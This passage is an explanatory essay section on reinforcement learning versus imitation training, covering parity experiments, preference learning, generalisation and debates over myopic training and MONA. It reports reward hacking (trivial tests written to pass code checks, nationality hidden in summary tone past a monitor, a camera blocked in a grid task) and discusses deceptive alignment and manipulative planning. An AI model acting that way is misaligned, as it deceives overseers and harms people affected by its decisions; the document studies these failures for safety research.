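Let $p$ be the fraction of long solutions in the corpus. Cross-entropy trains the model to reproduce this fraction, so it writes a long, correct solution with probability $p$ and otherwise guesses. Its overall accuracy is $(1 + p)/2$, or 62.5% at $p = 0.25$.

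Always choosing the most probable token makes the result worse. The first running product is simply the first number, $x_1$. A short answer happens to equal $x_1$ half the time, so $x_1$ is the most probable opening, with a probability of $(1+p)/2$. The probability of continuing after it is

$$\frac{p}{(1 + p)/2} = \frac{2p}{1 + p},$$

which is 0.4 at $p = 0.25$. The model therefore writes $x_1$ and stops, and it is right only half the time. It continues only if $p$ is above 1/3. In experiments with transformers, Tsilivis and colleagues found a threshold at about the same value. With $d = 50$ and $p = 0.25$, accuracy stayed at chance after 50,000 updates of 256 sequences each.

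Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy to 100% within very few updates, and the typical response grew from one token to 50. The calculation is simplest for STaR. All the long solutions pass the filter but only half of the guesses do, so the new fraction of long solutions is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)/2} = \frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

This doubles the odds of a long solution in each round. One round raises the probability from 25% to 40%, which is above the threshold. Starting from 1%, passing the threshold takes six rounds. For a simplified linear model, Tsilivis and colleagues prove that the number of rounds grows only with $\log\frac{1-p}{p}$, and that the total training needed is polynomial in $d$ unless long solutions are exponentially rare.

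This is the two-token problem again, with stopping and continuing in place of A and B. After $x_1$, stopping leads to a right answer half the time and continuing always does, but cross-entropy depends only on how often the corpus stops, which is 60% of the time. An outcome reward credits the decision to continue for the correct answer that comes many tokens later.

The imitator already produced correct long solutions to the parity task in a quarter of its samples, so reward made these solutions more common rather than teaching the model how to compute parity. This also explains why reinforcement learning can fail. In a similar experiment on multiplying seven-digit numbers, with full working in 10% of the examples, the model hadn't learned to use the working after 38 GPU hours, so reward had nothing to reinforce. Reinforcement learning could also fail on parity if it started too early in pretraining.

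Results on a pretrained model are less clear-cut. Tsilivis and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K with full solutions in only 5% of examples. Accuracy levelled off below that of a model trained only on full solutions. Reinforcement learning quickly closed the gap and then raised accuracy further, with responses that no longer resembled the fine-tuning data. Tsilivis and colleagues suspect that this later gain draws on material from pretraining.

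### Is checking easier than generating?

The parity result depends on a grader that has access to the right answer. In training on human preferences, the grader is usually another network fitted to those same preferences, so it is less obvious why training a reward model first should help. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury et al., 2025) compares two ways to train a policy on human choices between pairs of responses. In the online method, a developer trains a reward model to predict the choices, then trains the policy on its own samples, scored by the reward model. The offline method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), fits the policy to the choices without a separate reward model.

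DPO relies on the formula for $\pi^*$. Solving it for the reward gives

$$R(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

$Z$ cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt, so a policy can act as its own reward model. Swamy and colleagues prove that the online and offline methods give the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards and training finds the exact optimum. The policy's samples can't add information about human preferences, because the reward model that labels them was trained on the same comparisons.

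In practice, the online method did better. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise posts, using DPO's loss for both methods so only the data differed. For the online method, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt and trained on the ones the reward model ranked highest and lowest. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online policies consistently scored 10 to 12 percentage points higher across different amounts of preference data.

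They tested several explanations. Extra training steps didn't explain the gap, and nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped. They favour the explanation that checking a summary is simpler than writing one, so a network can learn a good checker from fewer examples than it would need to learn a good writer directly. Reinforcement learning then turns the checker into a policy, which limits the search to policies that are optimal for some simple checker.

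This argument depends on responses being longer than one token. With one-token responses, the best policy has probabilities proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}$, so the policy follows directly from the reward, and learning one should be as hard as learning the other. With longer responses, the policy must also account for how good all the possible continuations are at each prefix, while a checker only has to judge the finished text.

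The theory therefore predicts that the online advantage will disappear for very short responses. With summaries limited to two words, the advantage shrank to about one percentage point. It disappeared when ROUGE-L, a score for word overlap with a reference summary, replaced human preferences. Computing that score requires the reference, and a model that has the reference can copy it.

These tests support the explanation but don't rule out others. Two-word summaries leave less room for any method to improve, and GPT-4o both supplied the training comparisons and judged the results. A checker for word overlap has to predict a reference summary it isn't given, which limits how useful its scores can be. The case for reinforcement learning is simpler when a program checks the answers, because the program gives each new sample a label that wasn't in the original data.

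### Does reward improve generalisation?

If reinforcement learning favours policies that satisfy a simple checker, those policies might also work better in unfamiliar situations. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) reports that models trained with reinforcement learning handled changed rules better than models trained with supervised fine-tuning, both on a card game called GeneralPoints and on a visual navigation task. In GeneralPoints, the model must combine four cards into an expression equal to 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The model still needed some supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning to produce answers in a stable format.

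Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, repeated the game but also tested the model at earlier points in fine-tuning. Performance under the new rules peaked early and then fell, even as performance under the original rules kept improving. Reinforcement learning recovered much of the loss. In a later paper, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, found a similar pattern after training on mathematics and testing on six other benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, following instructions and safety. The table gives accuracy outside the training task:

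| Model and test | Best checkpoint during SFT | End of SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B, new card values | 17.5 | 9.0 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, new card values | 19.7 | 17.1 | 19.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, six benchmarks | 55.3 | 51.1 | 54.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, six benchmarks | 46.4 | 42.0 | 43.6 |

The full table suggests that reinforcement learning mostly restores general ability that the later part of fine-tuning had removed. Comparing only the last two columns makes this recovery look like new general ability.

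The evidence for this conclusion also has limits. Jin and colleagues chose the best checkpoint by its score on the same test they report, which makes supervised fine-tuning look better than it should. The card-game results may be noisy too. Their percentages are consistent with a test of 234 problems, and if the test was that size, Qwen's recovery amounts to six problems. Llama's changes are larger and harder to attribute to chance.

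Recovery also depended on the checkpoint from which reinforcement learning started. For Llama on the card game, reinforcement learning worked only from checkpoints between about 420 and 1,200, where the model solved roughly 40% to 80% of problems under the original rules. If nearly all attempts fail or nearly all succeed, their rewards rarely differ, so the policy gradient provides little training signal.

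These results don't fit easily with the general explanation that checking is easier than generating. Under that theory, reinforcement learning should find better policies than supervised fine-tuning on the training task itself. But on the mathematics benchmarks, which are close to the training data, reinforcement learning left the average almost unchanged, moving it from 62.5 to 62.9 for the larger model and from 51.0 to 50.8 for the smaller one. These scores count a problem as solved if any of several attempts is right, though, so they could miss an improvement in the typical attempt. The theory also doesn't directly predict results on the new card values, since the checker used in training applies the old ones.

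One part of the card-game result does fit the theory. Many hands have several correct solutions, and a checker accepts all of them. For the cards 5, 4, 10 and 7, both $(7-5) \times 10 + 4$ and $4 + 10 \times (7-5)$ equal 24. If only one is in the training data, cross-entropy training lowers the probability of the other, starting with its first token. Jin and colleagues suggest that rewarding any correct answer lets reinforcement learning undo some of the damage.

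Supervised fine-tuning may be able to avoid this damage. Jin and colleagues found that rotations of the main directions in the network's weight matrices accompanied the loss of generality. A version of fine-tuning designed to limit those rotations kept more accuracy under the new rules, with similar accuracy under the old ones. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the training examples to narrow the gap. Both remedies still train on demonstrations with the cross-entropy loss and a one-token horizon, so at least some of the difference in generalisation doesn't come from the reward or from how far credit extends across tokens.

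## How the training horizon bears on a model's goals

Some alignment researchers have hoped that short training horizons would make models safer, because training that never gives an action credit for what happens later would seem to give a model no reason to develop goals about later events. They call training with a one-step horizon "myopic" and disagree about how much it constrains the resulting model's goals.

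The horizon is a property of the training method, while a goal is an outcome that the trained model reliably acts to bring about, even in situations that training never covered. No theorem connects the two, so arguments about how the horizon affects a model's goals depend on guesses about which models gradient descent tends to find.

### Dense feedback and instrumental behaviour

In *Implied “utilities” of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow*, the blogger Porby makes a case for short horizons. Porby expects a "simulator", a model trained to predict text, to develop much less "instrumentality" than an agent with a sparse reward. Instrumentality is the learned tendency to take actions now in order to earn a reward later. The agent has to learn such intermediate actions or it earns nothing, but the simulator never needs them because training compares each of its outputs with the right answer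 immediately.

The number of constraints also matters. An agent that gets one score per game could earn it while pursuing many different goals. A predictor has trillions of targets, which rule out far more goals. In the extreme case, the model's only "values" concern which output to give in which context. Giving that output fully satisfies them, so the model has no use for resources or influence.

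Porby connects this to reinforcement learning through reward shaping. Suppose a simulated robot has to reach position 100 on a track. Rewarding only its arrival often fails, so the developer also rewards forward speed. The developer could then reward how the robot moves, and eventually attach an informative reward to every possible output. Porby suggests that the gradients would then resemble those of a predictive loss, and that prediction and reinforcement learning therefore don't differ in kind.

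The one-token identity only partly supports this, because its reward must change at every update, unlike an ordinary shaped reward. Porby's shaping also differs from potential-based shaping, because the developer keeps adding rewards until the original goal hardly matters.

Whether the reward is "dense" also depends on the description, since the whole-response version of the identity has a sparse reward. Under either description, a token's update does not depend on what the token leads to, and this supports Porby's argument better than the density of the reward does.

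Porby also acknowledges that dense feedback constrains a model much less outside the training distribution. A network might contain a mesa-optimiser, a learned process that searches for ways to achieve its own goal. The mesa-optimiser could predict training text extremely well but behave differently in unfamiliar situations. To survive training, it would have to predict better than the alternatives, acquire its goal early, and already be capable enough by then to hide it. Porby considers this path "hard and unnatural" but not impossible. Porby predicts that models with low instrumentality will mostly produce nonsense in unfamiliar situations instead of competently pursuing the wrong goal, and calls for experiments to test this.

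### Prediction scores and imitated planners

One commenter on the post objects to the word "reward", arguing that rewards in reinforcement learning apply to outcomes in the world, while a prediction loss scores the text itself. Porby replies that an agent's behaviour is also part of the world, so an agent can have preferences about it.

The formal definition supports Porby's position, since a reward is just a number attached to an action in a state. But the objection is a useful warning against treating the reward as something the model wants. The expected implicit reward of cross-entropy is 1 whatever the model predicts, so a model that wanted to maximise it would have no reason to prefer one prediction to another.

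The commenter also considers GFlowNets to be simulators, although these generative models are usually trained by scoring complete outputs. On this view, a model can be a simulator without immediate feedback. Porby agrees that token-by-token prediction isn't fundamentally unique.

Another commenter's more serious objection is that a model that imitates planners can itself plan, even if it was trained with a one-token horizon. A model that can imitate a conversation could imitate a committee of ten smart people talking at a thousand times normal speed. A prompt could tell the committee's members that they want to destroy humanity, and with a network connection they could carry out their plans.

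Porby accepts this objection and describes low instrumentality as necessary but not sufficient for one path to safety. The objection also fits the evidence that next-token training can produce computation that is useful only many tokens later. A short horizon may make a model less likely to have distant goals of its own, but it doesn't stop the model from reproducing the goals of the people it imitates.

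### Training on whole responses

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually gives one score to each response, as OpenAI did with summaries. Researchers disagree about whether scoring whole responses makes a model more dangerous than a next-token predictor. The main concern is deceptive alignment, in which a model has a long-term goal that its developers don't share and behaves well in training to advance that goal.

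Sceptics of the distinction point out that RLHF also trains a model to predict the tokens of high-reward responses, with negative weights on worse-than-average ones. Pretraining text also reflects some long-range optimisation, since people often write to achieve something. Both methods can therefore produce models that choose words for their consequences, and the sceptics consider it unclear how either objective shapes a model's internal computation.

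They add that a model that cared only about its score on the current response would have no reason to prepare a betrayal for next year. The dangerous model has a goal that extends much further, and it could pursue that goal by earning high rewards or by predicting tokens well. Lengthening the training horizon from one token to one response is therefore not the relevant difference for deception.

Others argue that optimising whole responses selects for planning. The policy with the highest reward would work out which sequence of tokens has the strongest effect on the rater, then write it one token at a time. The best next-token predictor, by contrast, needs only about as much planning as the people who wrote the text. For example, if human players of a game always make the same weak move, a capable imitator will make it too, while a model trained to win will eventually find a better one.

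The sceptics accept the example and agree that reinforcement learning can surpass its demonstrators, though they note that a predictor might also play above human level if its prompt said that the player had won. They also agree that reinforcement learning's ability to surpass its demonstrators adds a danger, because a model might find outputs that score well by harming or manipulating the evaluator. The disagreement is about whether training on whole responses makes a model more likely to hide a long-term goal. The sceptics have asked for a detailed argument that it does, and saw no evidence that settled the question.

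"Weighted prediction" accurately describes a single update but leaves out the cumulative effect of many. In the two-token task, repeatedly cloning only the successful responses multiplies the odds of opening with A by 2.25 each round. A model that starts at the expert's 30% reaches 96% after five rounds, so its final policy differs from the expert's even though each round only imitates selected examples.

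This supports the claim about planning within a response, but not the claim about deception. No gradient in either method depends on what happens after the episode ends. If a model acquires a goal about what happens after that point, the goal is a by-product of training, and we can't tell from episode length alone which method is more likely to produce it.

### What an imitator won't do on purpose

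A simpler argument for imitation is that an imitator won't deliberately do something its demonstrator wouldn't do, whereas reinforcement learning can find creative and harmful ways to earn reward. This argument doesn't depend on deception or on how a model represents its goals, and some people who doubt that the horizon matters for deception still accept it.

A perfect imitator is exactly as likely as the demonstrator to give any particular harmful response. A KL penalty during reinforcement learning sets a looser limit by restricting how much more likely the optimal policy can be than the imitator to give such a response.

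The limit applies only to deliberate harm, since a cloned policy can still do harm by mistake in states the expert never visited. It also depends on how the demonstrator behaves. For a pretrained model, the demonstrators are everyone who contributed to the corpus, including people who would do harm, and the prompt affects which of them the model imitates.

### Demonstrations the model can copy

A demonstrator is useful only if the model can copy it. A system might be good enough at persuasion to manipulate the person who rates its work, but unable to do the work as a person would. Rating its output would then be unsafe, and imitation would fail. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposes a compromise in which the human does the task in a way that the system can imitate.

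Christiano describes a game between a human, Hugh, and two AI systems, Arthur and Eva. Hugh and Arthur each attempt a task, and Eva guesses which of them produced each output. Hugh always completes the task but otherwise tries to make his output look like Arthur's. Training rewards Arthur for outputs that Eva attributes to Hugh. This is a form of adversarial imitation in which the demonstrator also adapts.

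The parity task shows why this could help, since a model can easily copy a person who writes out every running product but not one who writes only the answer.

If the game works, Arthur learns any task in the "intersection" of the two players' abilities. Suppose Arthur fails at a task. Hugh still succeeds, and Christiano assumes that Eva can learn to tell success from failure, so she can tell the players apart. Her judgements divide the successful methods into those she attributes to Hugh and those she attributes to Arthur, and neither player can find a method that she would attribute to the other. The intersection may be very small; for example, if Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, it contains no way of moving.

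Hugh's choices contain all the planning towards consequences in the world, so training never rewards Arthur for those consequences, which is an advantage for safety. Hugh is very unlikely to take a catastrophic action, so if Eva can recognise one, she will attribute it to Arthur and training will discourage it.

However, the scheme requires Hugh to understand Eva's judgements well enough to adapt to them, and results from adversarial training suggest that Eva and Arthur must stay roughly equal in ability. Going beyond the intersection requires a separate bootstrapping process, and Christiano is less certain how often that would work.

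Eva judges whole outputs, so credit can extend well beyond one token. Training still doesn't optimise for consequences, because the reward measures imitation. The source of the reward therefore provides the safety that other proposals seek from a short horizon.

### One-step rewards that contain a forecast

Another proposal keeps a one-step horizon but replaces demonstrations with an overseer's approval. The overseer rates each action, and the action gets credit only for that rating. Because the learning algorithm doesn't account for later consequences, the overseer has to consider them when rating.

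Richard Ngo criticised myopic training in a 2020 essay, which began a long debate. One of his objections is that a one-step reward can bring the long term back if it contains a forecast of long-term value. Let $M(s,a)$ be the overseer's rating. If it equals the best return obtainable after taking action $a$, the highest-rated action is the one that full-horizon reinforcement learning would choose. The conversion also works in reverse. With deterministic transitions, a full-horizon learner with the reward

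$$r(s,a) = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

has the same best policy as a myopic learner trained on $M$. Setting the discount factor to zero therefore doesn't remove long-term objectives from training, because they can be inside the reward.

Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, retells Ngo's example of an AI writing a book. The overseer reads the opening paragraph and imagines how the book will turn out. The book will be propaganda for AI, but the overseer either doesn't notice or mainly thinks about how well it will sell. The overseer rates the paragraph highly, so one-step training reinforces the start of a long manipulative plan.

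Defenders of myopic training reply that mistakes in approval are less dangerous than mistakes in an outcome reward. Suppose an agent whose job is to collect berries starts building something that will later deceive its overseer. Under myopic training, those steps look strange to the overseer and earn no approval. Under full-horizon training, the high score that follows the deception would reinforce them. This defence depends on the overseer approving only of steps whose usefulness they understand.

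Myopic training makes the overseer's job harder. If an agent sends an email, the overseer in a full-horizon method can wait for the reply before giving the reward, but in a myopic method the overseer has to judge the email when the agent sends it. The overseer could wait and rate the email after seeing the reply, but this would weaken the protection. If a series of manipulative actions led to an impressive result, the overseer might then approve of every action in the series.

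Defenders and critics of myopic training agree that it needn't produce a model that thinks only one step ahead. They mainly disagree about whether people can judge an action without forecasting its consequences. Defenders think people often can, and they expect AI assistance to keep the overseer more capable than the model. Critics doubt that this would work for agents that need to find new strategies.

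### A short horizon with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a method of this kind at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In each state, the agent learns to maximise

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The approval must not depend on observing what the action actually led to.

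In MONA's experiments with language models, a step is a whole response of up to 4,096 tokens, not a single token, and every token in the response still receives credit. By this definition, RLHF on single replies is myopic, although people debating RLHF treat it as the non-myopic case.

MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, where an agent earns a high score in an undesired way that requires at least two steps. Two of the experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, in two-step tasks. Farquhar and colleagues gave ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA the same rewards. The two methods differed in horizon alone, so only ordinary training credited the first response with the reward for the second.

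In the programming task, the model first wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness, and the code earned a reward for the share of tests it passed. After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, each test used a list that was already sorted, and the code returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote code that sorted the list. It earned a lower training reward but did better on separate high-quality tests, and this pattern held over ten runs of each method.

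Filan asked why MONA didn't also produce trivial tests, since they are correct and easy to write. David Lindner, one of the paper's authors, replied that the scoring model probably scored thorough tests somewhat higher, even though its instructions concerned validity and correctness. Without credit for the second step, the choice of tests depends on those scores and on the existing habits of the model being trained. If trivial tests had earned a slightly higher score in the first step, MONA would have reinforced them as well.

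In the loan task, the model summarised an application without mentioning nationality, then used only the summary to accept or reject it. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average without nationality was 0.4. MONA scored roughly that. Ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher by hiding nationality in the tone of the summary, which was more negative for English applicants than Welsh applicants. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the stated nationality, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply and MONA's did not.

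A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary, but the penalty made little difference. In one run the team accidentally reversed it, and the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning still hid the information in the same way. The training horizon seems to explain the difference between the two methods here better than the approval signal does.

The problem Ngo raised also appeared in an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues. They replaced the approval reward for a summary with the result of letting a frozen copy of the model make the decision. The horizon was still one step, but hacking returned because the model learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, and the frozen copy responded to it. A one-step horizon therefore isn't enough to prevent hacking if the reward includes the outcome.

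### Varying the horizon directly

In the third environment, Camera Dropbox, an agent on a 4×4 grid earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per move. The developers want it to push in just one box, and a camera ends the episode when it detects this. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on a policy that behaves as intended, and varied the horizon from one step to the full 50 while keeping the reward function the same.

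Longer horizons made hacking more common. With accurate approval, a one-step horizon was enough for the intended behaviour. When the team added random noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave good performance without hacking. The range of safe horizons was wider when blocking the camera required more boxes. In practice, a developer wouldn't know how many steps the simplest hack takes, so they would have to choose a conservatively short horizon.

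This trend doesn't always hold. In one decision problem in the paper, a one-step agent earns a total of 91 and a two-step agent earns −91, because the choice that looks best over two steps leads to a bad outcome later. A short-horizon agent could also stumble on the first part of a hack if that part earns a high reward on its own.

The team also trained neural networks in Camera Dropbox. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from the team's released data. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning hacked in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%, while agents trained with MONA hacked in none and behaved as intended in 99.9%. In another test, MONA removed the hacking from a policy that always hacked at the start of training. This suggests that MONA changes what training reinforces and doesn't just keep the agent from discovering the hack.

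Heath's own experiments replaced the ideal approval with a learned one. The reward was one classifier's prediction of intended behaviour minus another's prediction of hacking. In the best run, the agent never hacked but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run used 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The runs covered horizons of one and four steps, but they provide little evidence about the effect of the horizon because they were so short and mostly used one random seed. The overseer also learned from examples of hacking, whereas MONA is meant for cases where nobody can recognise the hack.

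These experiments all measure behaviour in the training environment, and none directly measures a model's goals. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes an incentive for multi-step hacking but doesn't guarantee that none will occur. If other training has given a model a lasting character, the model might pursue hacks that MONA never rewarded. MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks, such as code that recognises each test input and returns the expected answer.

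### What a short horizon costs

MONA can still do better than imitation. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the expected return from continuing with the expert's policy, the resulting policy does at least as well as the expert in every state. In the two-token task, MONA would always start with the better method, A, whereas a perfect imitator would copy the expert's preference for B.

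MONA can't learn good strategies whose value the overseer doesn't see. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also notes that myopic training reduces performance. It treats approval as a way to limit that loss, but one that a very powerful agent could still exploit. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they expected that developers could detect and correct reward hacking in them.

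Their example of a lost strategy is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised expert players and turned out to be excellent. Filan doubts it's the best example, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. He thinks some opening moves that later Go programs discovered are better examples, since people had to look about ten moves ahead to see why they worked. Lindner expects myopic training to reach well beyond human level anyway, because people can often recognise a good research proposal that they wouldn't have thought of.

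Filan suggests testing this by training a program like AlphaGo with a strong amateur's judgement as its approval signal, then measuring how far it surpasses the amateur. Go has an exact final score, so the experiment would show how much the short horizon reduces playing strength.
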